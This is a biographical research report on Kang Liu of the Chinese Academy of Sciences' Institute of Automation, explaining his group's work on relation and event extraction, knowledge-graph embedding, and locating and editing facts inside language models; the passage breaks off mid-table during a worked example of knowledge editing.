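# Kang Liu (刘康): career and research, from information extraction to knowledge in language models

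## Who is Kang Liu, and what has his career been?

Kang Liu (刘康) is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing at the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院自动化研究所, or CASIA), in Beijing. He received his doctorate from the institute in 2010 and has been a full professor there since 2019. For most of his career he has worked on extracting facts from text and storing them in searchable databases. More recently, he and his colleagues have also studied how large language models store facts and how developers might change or delete them after training.

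Liu's work on language models connects him with AI safety. A developer may want a model to forget a private address or a dangerous recipe, and then needs to know whether rewording the question brings the information back. Liu co-authored RWKU, a benchmark for this kind of deletion, and a paper on how well deletion stands up to attack. Both appear in *Book Chapter and Proceedings Edited*, the publication list of his colleague Yubo Chen. It would be a stretch to call Liu a safety researcher, though, since CASIA's staff profile gives his fields as natural language processing, information extraction, question answering, information retrieval and machine learning.

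### The basic ideas

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, search and question answering. Conventional programs have trouble with ordinary prose because writers can state the same fact in many ways. Information extraction is the part of the field that turns free text into structured records. Given a news report, an extraction system identifies the people, places and organizations (the entities), how they are related (the relations), and what happened, when and to whom (the events).

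A record is usually a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. A system might turn the sentence "Paris, the French capital, lies on the Seine" into (Paris, capital of, France) and (Paris, lies on, Seine). A knowledge graph is a large store of triples in which each entity is a node and each relation is a labelled link between two nodes. A program can follow one link and then another, so it can work out which river runs through the capital of France even if no document in its collection describes the river that way.

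A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training improves its predictions by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, of which there are usually billions. A trained model can complete "The capital of France is" without looking anything up, so the fact must be in the parameters in some form, even though nobody entered it as a triple. An editor who finds a wrong link in a knowledge graph can fix it and leave the rest alone. Correcting an LLM is much harder because it has no labelled entry for Paris to edit.

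### Career

Liu was a doctoral student at CASIA from September 2006 to July 2010, according to CASIA's profile, and has been a researcher (研究员) there since November 2019. This is the top rank in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, equivalent to full professor. He began publishing while he was a doctoral student, and csauthors.net's *Kang Liu*, a page of compiled bibliographic data, lists at least 277 papers between 2007 and 2024.

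Little is documented about the nine years between Liu's doctorate and his professorship. *Relation Classification via Convolutional Deep Neural Network* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists his address as the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition (NLPR), the CASIA laboratory where he had trained, so he was at CASIA by 2014 at the latest. From January 2015 to June 2018 he led a national-level project on technology for solving problems that require a computer to connect facts and reason from them. His rank in those years is not on public record. He may have been an assistant researcher and then an associate researcher, which are the normal steps.

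The profile also doesn't give his education before 2006 or name his doctoral supervisor. Jun Zhao, the senior professor in his group, is the most likely candidate, though the evidence is not conclusive. Zhao had been at CASIA since 2002, supervised at least one other member of the present group, and is a co-author on most of Liu's papers.

Liu is also affiliated with the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences (UCAS). *CCKS 2019 知识图谱评测技术报告* (韩, 王 and colleagues, 2020), a report on a set of knowledge-graph competitions, lists Liu, Chen and Zhao at both NLPR and the university's School of Artificial Intelligence. The two affiliations are closely linked, because UCAS is the academy's own university and its students do their research in the academy's institutes. For example, Yuanzhe Zhang, a CASIA associate professor and frequent co-author of Liu's, studied at CASIA from 2011 to 2016 and has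 his doctorate from UCAS, according to *Welcome to my Homepage*.

Several of Liu's colleagues teach at the university, including Zhao, who teaches a course on knowledge engineering, and Chen, who teaches one on knowledge graphs. Both report receiving an outstanding-course award from UCAS in 2021. Liu may well teach too, but his CASIA profile lists no teaching, and no course under his name has turned up elsewhere.

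On a 2023 paper, Liu also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate research institute, as an affiliation. This is weak evidence that he held a job there. Neither CASIA nor his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Kang Liu 0001*, lists a post at the academy.

The laboratory named on his papers has also changed, from NLPR to the Laboratory of Cognition and Decision Intelligence for Complex Systems. Both belong to CASIA, so he did not change employer. CASIA's page on Zhao (*赵军*) lists the newer laboratory (复杂系统认知与决策重点实验室), while its profile of Liu still lists NLPR. The most likely explanation is that Liu's profile is out of date, since the newest paper on it is from 2016. CASIA gives no reason for the laboratory change on either page. Zhao and Liu both took on the new name while the street address stayed the same, which fits a reorganization inside the institute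 better than a personal move by Liu.

### The group and its author lists

Liu works in a group that Zhao calls Natural Language Processing & Knowledge Engineering. Zhao earned his doctorate at Tsinghua University in 1998, spent four years as a postdoctoral researcher in Hong Kong and then joined CASIA. He has led several large state projects, including a national programme on semantic understanding, and reports more than 28,000 citations of his work.

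Shizhu He, an associate professor, completed his doctorate under Zhao in 2016. He works on question answering and reasoning over knowledge graphs, and more recently on getting large and small models to learn together. Chen works mainly on information extraction, especially event extraction, and on building knowledge graphs. His systems have done well in competitions on medical text. Pengfei Cao also moved into language models from related work. His first-author papers from 2023 listed in dblp deal with events, and since 2024 he has co-authored much of the group's work on how models store facts and how to edit or remove them. Zhang's interests include interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

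Each paper has many authors, but their order gives a rough idea of Liu's role. In this field, the first author is usually the student who did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior person who supervised it. CASIA's page on Zhao lists 43 papers for 2024, all co-written by Liu. Zhao is last on 26 of them and Liu on 17. The list for 2025 covers only part of the year and has 21 papers by both men, with Zhao last on 16 and Liu on five.

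The papers seem to come from two overlapping teams, with Liu as the senior figure in one of them. Cao is an author on 29 of the 42 papers that end with Zhao's name, but on only one of the 22 that end with Liu's. The papers that end with Liu's name lean towards document retrieval, data-science agents and rule learning, although a few are about locating and editing facts in models. Most of the work on deleting knowledge, perhaps the topic closest to safety, comes from the other team. Liu is second from last, before Zhao, on RWKU and on the paper about attacks. On a third paper, RULE, which ML Anthology's *Liu, Kang* dates to NeurIPS 2025, he is third from last and Chen is last.

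CASIA's list of Zhao's publications also understates Liu's independence, because it leaves out papers Liu published without him. The author page *Kang Liu* in the online paper archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) lists 13 papers for 2026. Liu is the last author on seven and Zhao on four. One of Liu's seven, on compressing models so that they use fewer computing resources, does not involve Zhao.

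These counts don't show who had the idea, who met the student every week or who paid for the computers. Customs for ordering authors also vary, and 韩 and colleagues note on their report that its authors appear in no particular order. For most papers, the safest description is "Liu and his colleagues", along with the first author's name.

### Awards and offices

Liu's best-documented honour is the best-paper award at COLING 2014, an international computational linguistics conference in Dublin. Both CASIA and Zhao record the award. The winning paper presented a neural network that classifies the relation between two entities in a sentence. Liu was the second of five authors, after Daojian Zeng.

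Liu may have shared in two Chinese prizes for projects that Zhao led, but this is unconfirmed. In 2018 the Chinese Information Processing Society gave a first prize in its Qian Weichang awards to a platform for acquiring knowledge from large collections of text. In 2019 the city of Beijing gave a first prize for scientific and technological progress to the group's methods for building large knowledge graphs. Such prizes go to a ranked list of people. Zhao is first on both lists, and Chen, in *Paper Award*, puts himself fourth on the 2018 list and fifth on the 2019 one. Liu could therefore be second or third, and given his seniority it would be surprising if he were on neither list. But his own CASIA profile mentions neither prize, and no official list of winners that names him has been found.

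Liu very probably shared one more award, the best-poster prize at the 2023 International Semantic Web Conference. Zhao and Chen both report winning it, and dblp lists only one paper by Liu from that conference's session for posters, demonstrations and industry, which he wrote with both of them. The paper describes CogNet2, a knowledge base that combines linguistic knowledge, facts about the world and common sense.

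Liu became chair of the youth working committee of the Chinese Information Processing Society on 5 May 2018. CASIA's profile still lists him in the post, but the page is out of date and this may have changed. In 2024 he co-signed the editorial for a special issue of the journal *Machine Intelligence Research* on commonsense knowledge with Yangqiu Song and Jeff Z. Pan. A scholar-profile aggregator also lists research awards from Google and conference roles, but these are unconfirmed and CASIA's profile does not mention them.

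### Other researchers named Kang Liu

Kang Liu is a common name. dblp has 20 other numbered entries for people called Kang Liu, plus a page for papers it has not yet assigned to anyone.

Readers interested in AI safety are most likely to confuse the Kang Liu at CASIA with a namesake who took a doctorate in electrical engineering at New York University and works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *Liu Kang* now lists this namesake as an associate researcher in Wuhan. He was the first author of a 2021 paper on hiding secrets in images that a neural network had supposedly stripped of private information. The Kang Liu at CASIA was not involved in that work.

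Another namesake is even easier to confuse with this report's subject, because he writes his name with the same two characters and also works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *刘康 Kang Liu*, a page from the academy's institute in Shenzhen (中国科学院深圳先进技术研究院), describes him as an associate researcher in geographic AI whose current interests include knowledge graphs of places and times. He shared in a 2022 prize from the Chinese Association of Automation, which could easily be credited by mistake to the Kang Liu at the Institute of Automation.

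Some indexes merge these people's publications. ML Anthology lists 51 under the name, but about 14 are someone else's, judging by the co-authors and subjects. These include the New York University paper and work on chest X-rays and on removing blur from photographs. The ACL archive does better, but it also has a second page titled *Kang Liu*, where the 2026 entry is a paper on language models that keep reasoning after finding the answer, written with none of his usual colleagues. Even dblp's numbered entry may include someone else's paper, a 2023 article on finding errors in mobile apps from user reviews, which is unlike his other work and has no familiar co-author. The most reliable way to check a paper is by the address printed on it, and then by whether Zhao, He, Chen or Cao is a co-author.

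## What did his group contribute to information extraction and knowledge graphs?

Four papers from 2014 and 2015 represent the work of Liu and his colleagues in these fields well. Three are about extracting facts from sentences, and the fourth is about predicting facts missing from a knowledge graph. Liu is neither first nor last author on any of them, so the credit is shared. The scores they reported were good for the time but have since been surpassed.

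### Relation classification

Relation classification is a narrow form of information extraction. The program receives a sentence with two nouns already marked and has to choose the relation between them from a fixed list. For "The spark started a fire", with "spark" and "fire" marked, the right answer is Cause-Effect.

Before 2014, most systems identified the relation between two nouns with a chain of language tools. One tool split the text into words, another tagged each word's part of speech, and a parser worked out the grammar. Engineers turned the output into features, such as the shortest grammatical path between the two nouns, and a statistical classifier learned which features went with which relation. Some systems compared whole parse trees instead, but these also needed a parser. Mistakes early in the chain carried over into the classifier. Nguyen and Grishman (2015), in *Relation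 Extraction*, describe the same weakness and add that all these tools lose accuracy on text unlike their training data.

The prize-winning COLING paper by Zeng and colleagues removed most of this chain. Their program starts from the words themselves, replacing each with a vector of 50 numbers from a ready-made table in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. It then joins each word's vector to those of the words immediately before and after it, giving 150 numbers per word.

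Word vectors alone aren't enough, because they would be the same whichever two nouns someone had marked. So the program also records how far each word is from each marked noun. Take the paper's example, "People have been moving back into downtown", with "People" and "downtown" marked:

| Word | Distance from "People" | Distance from "downtown" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | −6 |
| have | 1 | −5 |
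| been | 2 | −4 |
| moving | 3 | −3 |
| back | 4 | −2 |
| into | 5 | −1 |
| downtown | 6 | 0 |

Each distance has its own vector of five numbers. "Moving" therefore enters the network as 160 numbers: 150 for the word and its neighbours, five for the distance 3 and five for the distance −3.

In the next step, convolution, the network multiplies each word's 160 numbers by the same grid of weights to get 200 scores per word. Each score roughly measures how well the text around that word matches one pattern, perhaps a verb of motion soon after the first noun. Max pooling then keeps only the highest score for each pattern across the sentence. Sentences of any length therefore come out as 200 numbers, which a further layer reduces to 100.

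To this summary of the sentence the program adds what the authors call lexical features. These are the vectors of the two nouns and of the words next to them, plus the nouns' broader categories in WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. From the combined list the network computes a score *o* for each relation, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(relation i) = exp(oᵢ) / Σₖ exp(oₖ)

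Training adjusts the weights to make the correct relation more probable.

### How well it worked

The test was SemEval-2010 Task 8, a public dataset with 8,000 sentences for training and 2,717 for testing. Its 19 classes are nine relations, each in two directions, plus Other. Direction matters because a sentence can name the part first, as in "the handle of the axe", or the whole first, as in "the machine has two units". The official score is the average F1 over the nine relations, leaving out Other. F1 is a common measure that combines precision (the share of the program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds).

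Zeng and colleagues scored 82.7. The best earlier neural network, which built up the meaning of a phrase along its parse tree and used some extra features, scored 82.4. The best conventional classifier, which used about a dozen kinds of features and resources, scored 82.2. Zeng and colleagues report that their lead is statistically significant, but 0.3 points is a small margin. Reaching that score without a parser is more impressive.

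They also measured how much each component contributed. The sentence part of the network scored 78.9 by itself, but only 69.7 without the position features, which are simple distances. The lexical features scored 73.3 by themselves and 65.9 without the WordNet categories.

WordNet is the sort of hand-built resource the group hoped to avoid. The paper reports no score for the full system without it, so it is hard to say how much of the system's narrow lead comes from WordNet. The earlier neural network scored 79.1 without its extra features, about level with the 78.9 for the new network's sentence part, but the older network still needed a parse tree.

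Zeng and colleagues believed they were the first to use a convolutional network for relation classification, but Nguyen and Grishman cite a 2013 paper that had already done so (its first author is a different Liu). They also cite that paper and one from 2011, alongside Zeng's, for position vectors. Their own network took this approach further by dropping WordNet, using detectors of several widths and adjusting the position vectors during training, whereas Zeng's position vectors had stayed at their random starting values. They report that it beat the earlier systems on the same task.

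Nguyen and Grishman also point out how artificial the SemEval task is. Only 17.4 percent of its examples belong to Other. In the news and other documents they used, 90.4 percent of the entity pairs that shared a sentence had none of the relations of interest. A program that fills a knowledge graph from ordinary text therefore has to reject most of the pairs it finds, and SemEval hardly tests this.

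### Learning from unreliable labels

Labelling sentences by hand is slow, and a large knowledge graph may have more than a thousand relations. In 2009 Mintz and colleagues proposed a shortcut called distant supervision. If a knowledge graph already records that Steve Jobs founded Apple, a program can collect every sentence that mentions both and label them all as examples of the founder relation. This produces a lot of training data with almost no human effort.

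Many of the labels are false, though. For example, "Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985" mentions both names but isn't about founding the company. A classifier trained on such sentences will learn to identify people as founders in sentences that don't describe a founding.

In *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction via Piecewise Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2015) dealt with the false labels by grouping all the sentences that mention a given pair into a "bag" and labeling the bag rather than each sentence. During training, the network scores every sentence in the bag, picks the one that makes the bag's label most probable, and adjusts its weights using only that sentence. In a bag with one sentence about founding Apple and one about leaving it, the network should learn to pick the first. On new text, the trained system assigns a relation to a pair if at least one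 sentence supports it.

Other researchers had already used bags with hand-built features. The new part was combining bags with a neural network. But if no sentence in the bag states the relation, the network still picks one and learns from a false example. It also discards all but one sentence when a bag has several good ones.

The paper's other change was to max pooling. Ordinary max pooling keeps only each detector's highest score, which can show that a pattern appeared but not where. The paper's example is a sentence containing "Kojo Annan, the son of Kofi Annan". If a detector for "son of" scores 0.1 up to the first name, 0.9 between the names and 0.2 after the second, ordinary pooling keeps only the 0.9. Piecewise pooling cuts the sentence at the two names and keeps the highest score from each part, so the classifier gets 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, showing that the phrase came between the names.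 The network had 230 detectors, so it passed on 690 numbers.

Avoiding parsers also made practical sense because they make more mistakes on long sentences, and about half the sentences in the dataset had more than 40 words.

The authors trained the system on *New York Times* articles from 2005 and 2006, with labels from the knowledge graph Freebase, and tested it on articles from 2007. Checking the output against Freebase was unfair to every system, because Freebase is incomplete and a true fact missing from it counts as an error. So they also checked the highest-ranked new facts by hand:

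| Facts checked | Piecewise network with bags | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 86% correct | 85% correct |
| Top 200 | 80% | 75% |
| Top 500 | 69% | 61% |

At the top of the list, the two systems differ by only one fact in a hundred. The advantage appears further down, where the systems' confidence is lower. This manual check can't measure recall because nobody knows how many facts the articles contain. When checked against Freebase, the new system had higher precision than the older ones at every level of recall, but its recall reached only about 34 percent.

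Each change helped when tested separately. A larger version of the ordinary network still performed worse, which is decent evidence that the improvement came from keeping track of position.

### The same idea applied to events

Two months earlier, the group had published a similar pooling method for extracting events. An event has a trigger, which is the word that best expresses what happened, and arguments, which are the people, places and things involved, each with a role. In *Event Extraction via Dynamic Multi-Pooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2015) work through the example "In Baghdad, a cameraman died when an American tank fired on the Palestine Hotel."

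In this sentence, "died" is the trigger of a death event and "fired" is the trigger of an attack event. The cameraman is the victim of the first and a target of the second. A parser is little help in finding the second role because "cameraman" and "fired" are in different clauses with no direct grammatical link. Ordinary max pooling also has trouble because it keeps only one score per detector for the whole sentence, so evidence for the death may displace evidence for the attack.

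The system works in two stages. It first considers each word as a possible trigger, splitting the sentence in two at that word and pooling each part separately. Once it has a trigger, it considers each entity as a possible argument and splits the sentence into three, at the trigger and the entity. The pooling is called dynamic because the split points depend on which words are being considered. To decide how the cameraman relates to "fired", the system splits the sentence at those two words, and for "died" it splits at "cameraman" and "died".

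On ACE 2005, a standard dataset with 33 event types, the system scored an F1 of 69.1 for triggers and 53.5 for argument roles. The best earlier results, from two different systems, were 68.8 for triggers and 52.7 for roles. The gains were modest, and the system still missed more than half of the argument roles, even though the entities were already marked in the dataset.

The comparison with ordinary pooling is more informative. Chen and colleagues split the test sentences by the number of events in them:

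| | Ordinary pooling | Dynamic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers, one event | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Triggers, several events | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| Arguments, one event | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| Arguments, several events | 36.6 | 48.7 |

Separate pooling helped most in sentences with several events, as it should if it stops one event from hiding another. Such sentences were common enough to matter, at about 27 percent of the total.

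Word vectors also helped with trigger words that had never appeared with the same event type in training, which made up about a third of those in the test. On these words, features from word vectors scored 33.1, compared with 14.3 for traditional word features.

### Scoring the triples in a knowledge graph

A program can also look for missing facts by using the graph itself. One family of methods represents every entity and relation as a vector and treats a relation as a step from one entity to another. For a true triple with subject *h*, relation *r* and object *t*, the vectors should satisfy h + r ≈ t. For example, adding the vector for "capital of" to the vector for Paris should give a vector close to the one for France.

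This simple version, called TransE, has trouble when many entities have the same relation to another entity. Paris and Rouen both lie on the Seine. Because the same step must lead from each city to the river, training pushes the two cities towards the same point, although they differ in most other ways. A later method, TransR, gave each relation a matrix that transforms the entities before the step. This worked better but was slow, and each relation used the same matrix for all its entities, whether they were people or countries.

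Ji, He and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding via Dynamic Mapping Matrix*, proposed a cheaper and more flexible method called TransD. Each entity and relation has two vectors. One represents its meaning, and the other, marked with a small *p*, helps to build the transformation. The method first transforms the two entities and then measures how far the step misses (*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged):

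h⊥ = (rₚhₚᵀ + I)h

t⊥ = (rₚtₚᵀ + I)t

score = −‖h⊥ + r − t⊥‖²

A perfect match scores 0, and worse matches score lower. If h⊥ + r is (0.8, 0.4) and t⊥ is (0.8, 0.1), the two are 0.3 apart and the score is −0.09. Because the transformation depends on both the entity and the relation, Paris and Rouen can be close together for "lies on" and far apart for every other relation.

The method never has to build the matrices. When all the vectors have the same number of dimensions, the first line reduces to h⊥ = h + (hₚ·h)rₚ, which is much quicker to compute. On a PC, one round of training took 24 seconds, compared with 70 for TransR. Training replaces the subject or object of a true triple with a different entity, then adjusts the vectors until the true triple scores higher than the altered one by a set margin.

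In the main test, the researchers hid one entity in each triple and had the program rank every entity in the graph as its replacement. On a part of Freebase with 14,951 entities, the new method ranked the right entity in the top ten 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for an extended version of TransR and 47.1 percent for TransE. On a part of WordNet, the new method was barely ahead, with 92.5 percent against 92.3. The version with the best top-ten result on Freebase had a worse average rank than extended TransR.

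Ji and colleagues report that the method classified triples for one WordNet relation, "similar to", correctly only 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance. It also did relatively badly on people's gender and cause of death, because the other facts in the graph give few clues to them. Freebase had no birthplace for 71 percent of the people in it, and much of that information can't be worked out from the rest of the graph. Ji and colleagues suggest extracting such facts from text, which was the subject of the group's other papers.

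In 2018 Zhao, Liu, He and Chen published a Chinese textbook on the field, *知识图谱* (*Knowledge Graph*), with Higher Education Press. The same four and Yuanzhe Zhang followed it in 2022 with a book on algorithms and practice.

### How extraction works now

Researchers now usually start by prompting a large language model, which doesn't require training a new network. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) describes how a user can give a leading model a sentence and a list of allowed relations, perhaps with a few worked examples, and ask which relations the sentence expresses. Some researchers rephrase the task as a series of questions, and others put the guidelines for human labellers into the prompt.

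The trade-off is that the model may answer with a relation that isn't listed in the prompt, because the list guides its output but doesn't restrict it. The 2014 network could not do this, since its softmax covered only 19 outcomes.

Specialized training also remains useful. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* also reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters, after training on the task, can rival much larger models that work from instructions alone. *LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs* (2026) reports that language models did worse than parsers designed to predict the links between entities when the text contained a complicated web of relations. The language models had also received extra training on the task, and one of them had 14 billion parameters.

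## How did he move from knowledge graphs to the knowledge inside language models?

Liu's move began in 2022, when he and his colleagues used a language model to produce triples for a knowledge graph. In August 2023 they started publishing on where a model stores individual facts, and by 2024 this was one of their main subjects. Going by the titles, none of the 29 conference papers that dblp lists for Liu in 2023 is about locating or editing facts in a model. Of the 39 preprints it lists from February to September 2024, 11 are about how models store facts, how to change or delete those facts, or what happens when they conflict with a text.

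### Common sense from a language model

In *CN-AutoMIC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built a large Chinese commonsense knowledge graph. Its triples, such as (PersonX takes back the newspaper, intent, read the newspaper), describe what people usually want, feel or do in a situation. They didn't translate an English graph, which would have been easier, because some common sense is local. For example, in one English triple, a little girl wants to ask for Christmas presents.

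The team instead got its triples from mT5-XXL, a public multilingual model with 13 billion parameters. They gave it ten situations at a time and had it continue the list, which yielded about 100,000 situations after cleaning. They sorted these into things people do, things that happen to people, and states such as being tired, to avoid pointless questions such as what someone intended by being attacked. For each situation and each relation that suited it, the model generated ten possible endings.

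Three native speakers checked 4,000 of the 5.2 million raw triples and accepted 47.6 percent. The team trained filters on these judgements, and the strictest setting kept 1.1 million triples with an acceptance rate of 87.2 percent. An automatic translation of an English graph had a rate of only 38.7 percent. Another group's project, *Snowman* (2023), later applied much the same procedure to ChatGPT.

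### The 2023 survey

CN-AutoMIC was still an ordinary knowledge graph, with a language model as its source. A year later the group was treating the model itself as a store of knowledge. *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (2023), a Chinese-language survey by Chen, Guo, Liu and Zhao, calls large models a new carrier of human knowledge.

According to the survey, knowledge graphs and language models have nearly opposite strengths. A knowledge graph stores each fact explicitly, so people can read it, check it and follow the reasoning. But graphs are hard to build, cover a limited range of knowledge and generalize poorly. A language model learns facts, common sense and knowledge of language from unlabelled text, without anyone defining the categories first, but it has no explicit structure to search, sometimes generates false statements, and gives answers that are hard to explain.

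Chen and colleagues therefore argue for using both. Models can speed up extraction and widen a graph's coverage, while graphs can help to correct models and explain their answers. This argument is sensible but general, and they are more specific about the gaps in research on models. Researchers had mostly studied facts in the form of triples, and the editing methods of the time did not handle procedures, mathematics or knowledge of language well. The group's own experiments, described below, are also limited to facts that fit into triples.

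### How a network might store a fact

Most of these experiments start from an account that other groups developed. A typical language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part brings in information from other words in the text. The feed-forward part then processes each word's vector separately:

output = W₂ σ(W₁x)

Here *x* is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, and σ is a simple function that mostly lets high scores through. Multiplying *x* by W₁ gives each neuron a score for how well the input matches that neuron's pattern. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the output, in proportion to its score.

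In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that this works as a memory, with the pattern as the key and the added vector as the value. For example, a neuron that responds to text about France's capital might add a vector that makes "Paris" more likely as the next word. Chen and colleagues describe this account as the mainstream view in their survey. Dai and colleagues then looked for the neurons behind particular facts and named them knowledge neurons.

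To find them, researchers give the model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Tanzania is ___", and measure how much each neuron contributes to the right answer. If F is the probability of that answer, *a* the neuron's actual activation and *a₀* a neutral baseline, the contribution is:

(a − a₀) ∫₀¹ F′(a₀ + α(a − a₀)) dα

The method raises a neuron's activation gradually from a baseline to its actual level and adds up the effect of each step on the model's answer. Neurons whose total effect exceeds a chosen threshold count as knowledge neurons for that fact.

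### Shared and spare neurons

In the group's first paper on the subject, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model keeps one copy of a fact for all languages. (The first author is Yuheng Chen, not the survey's Yubo Chen.) They studied two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT, in English and Chinese. They located the neurons for the same fact in each language and kept those found in both. These "language-independent" neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers.

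They then turned these neurons up or down and compared the effect on the fact with the effect on an unrelated fact. The score is the sum of two ratios, one for each direction, so a score of 2 means that the fact changed no more than the unrelated one did.

| Neurons changed | English, m-BERT | English, m-GPT | Chinese, m-BERT | Chinese, m-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
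| One language's, tested in the other | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Each language's in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The Chinese results are impressive, but the English ones are barely above 2. The paper suggests that editing the languages separately may do worse than editing the shared neurons, but its table supports this only for Chinese. In English, changing each language's neurons in turn worked better. The test also only made existing facts stronger or weaker, which is easier than replacing one answer with another.

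Chen and colleagues also found that a model may have spare neurons for a fact. Turning off one of two neurons might make little difference, but turning off both makes the model lose the answer. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons, using a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. They looked only at pairs because there are too many larger combinations to test.

A follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), dropped the restriction to pairs and grouped neurons by the strength of the connections between them. In GPT-2, turning off some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the right answer by 9.3 percent on average, while turning off all of them lowered it by 55.6 percent, which is good evidence that the groups back each other up. In the same comparison, turning off all the pairs found by the earlier method lowered it by only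 0.9 percent.

Both papers also use these neurons to detect false statements, with less convincing results. The first reports an improvement of 167,150 percent for m-GPT in Chinese, but the figure is that large only because the comparison method had an F1 score of 0.0004. For m-BERT in English, F1 rose from 0.362 to 0.541. In the follow-up, the best result for LLaMA2-7b was a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.955. If half of the test statements were true, labeling every statement true would do about as well.

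### Different wordings, different neurons

If a fact has its own neurons, asking about it in different words should lead to the same ones. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found that it often doesn't. They tested GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b with several wordings of each question and measured how far the neurons overlapped:

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording ÷ neurons found for any wording

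Suppose three wordings lead to neurons {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {e, f}. Two of the six neurons appear more than once, so the consistency is 0.33. This measure is generous because a neuron counts as consistent if it appears for just two wordings.

Even so, all three localization methods they tried agreed in classifying 77 percent of facts in LLaMA3-8b as inconsistent, compared with 55 percent in LLaMA2-7b and 42 percent in GPT-2. These percentages depend on how the researchers chose the cut-off, and another way of choosing it gave 70, 70 and 53 percent. The raw scores are more informative. Even the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8b had an average consistency below 0.2.

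The low overlap could come from unreliable methods for finding neurons rather than from the model itself. Using three methods only partly addresses this, since all three rely on versions of the same calculation. The paper's editing experiment is better evidence. The researchers erased neurons for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, then tested the model on the original question, other wordings and unrelated questions. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

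| Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for every wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those active across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Higher is better in the first three score columns. Erasing the neurons for one wording hardly affected the others, while erasing the neurons for every wording damaged the model. The third row is the paper's own method, which favours neurons whose activity is high on average and varies little between wordings. It is a much better compromise, but it still failed on most questions.

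Chen and colleagues conclude that, for many facts, the neurons involved depend on how the question is worded rather than on the fact itself. They also suggest that attention helps to select these neurons. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, activity fell in the relevant neurons and changed little in others. They call the combined account query localization. It fits their results better than the idea that each fact has a fixed place, but it makes editing facts harder, because a developer can't list every way of asking a question.

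### Why repeated editing fails

Editing also has to work repeatedly, since a developer would make many changes to keep a model up to date. In *WilKE*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made 1,024 edits in a row to GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They concentrated on ROME, another group's editing method, which always changes the same layer of a given model. To measure the side effects, they changed a fact, changed it back and checked how far the parameters were from their starting values, whereas reversing an edit to a knowledge graph would leave no difference.

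Most edits added damage slowly, but a few caused sudden jumps. The same facts caused these jumps regardless of the order of the edits, for example changing Spain's capital to Valencia or the iPhone's maker to Boeing. Standard tests miss this problem because they make one edit and check mainly whether it worked. Hu and colleagues attribute the jumps to always editing the same layer. ROME edits layer 17 of GPT2-XL, but the important information for these facts comes from the first five layers, so forcing a new answer through layer 17 takes a very large change.

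Their own method, WilKE, chooses for each fact the layer where the required change is smallest relative to the layer's weights and its response to the text. After 1,024 edits, WilKE scored 19.3 out of 100 overall on GPT2-XL, compared with 13.2 for the best earlier method. On GPT-J it scored 14.6, compared with 8.7. The paper reports these gains as relative improvements of 46.2 and 67.8 percent, which is correct but makes the low scores look better. On GPT2-XL, WilKE scored 12.7 percent for leaving unrelated facts unchanged, compared with 35.0 percent for MEMIT, a version of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers.

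Six months later, the group offered a deeper explanation. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what one edit does to every other fact in the same layer. Here the key *k* is the full list of neuron activations that a piece of text produces, and the layer's second grid of weights, *W*, turns it into a value *Wk*. ROME and its relatives give a chosen key *kₑ* a new value *vₑ* by changing the grid as follows:

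W_new = W + δ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ), where δ = vₑ − Wkₑ

The matrix *C* summarizes a large collection of existing keys and adjusts for the directions they have in common. Multiplying the new grid by some other key *k* shows that its value has changed too:

change = p × δ, where p = kₑᵀC⁻¹k / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The number *p* measures the overlap between the two keys. If *p* is 0, the edit doesn't change the other fact, and if *p* is 1, the other fact changes as much as the edited one.

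For example, suppose keys have only two numbers, *C* is the identity matrix (so it drops out), and the output is a single score that is positive for Russian and negative for French. The grid starts as (1, 0.5). An editor changes the native language of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky from Russian to French, which moves his score from 1 to −1. So δ is −2, and the grid becomes (−1, 0.5).

| Person | Key | Overlap with Mayakovsky | Score before | Score after |
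|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Vladimir Bukovsky | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Someone unrelated | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

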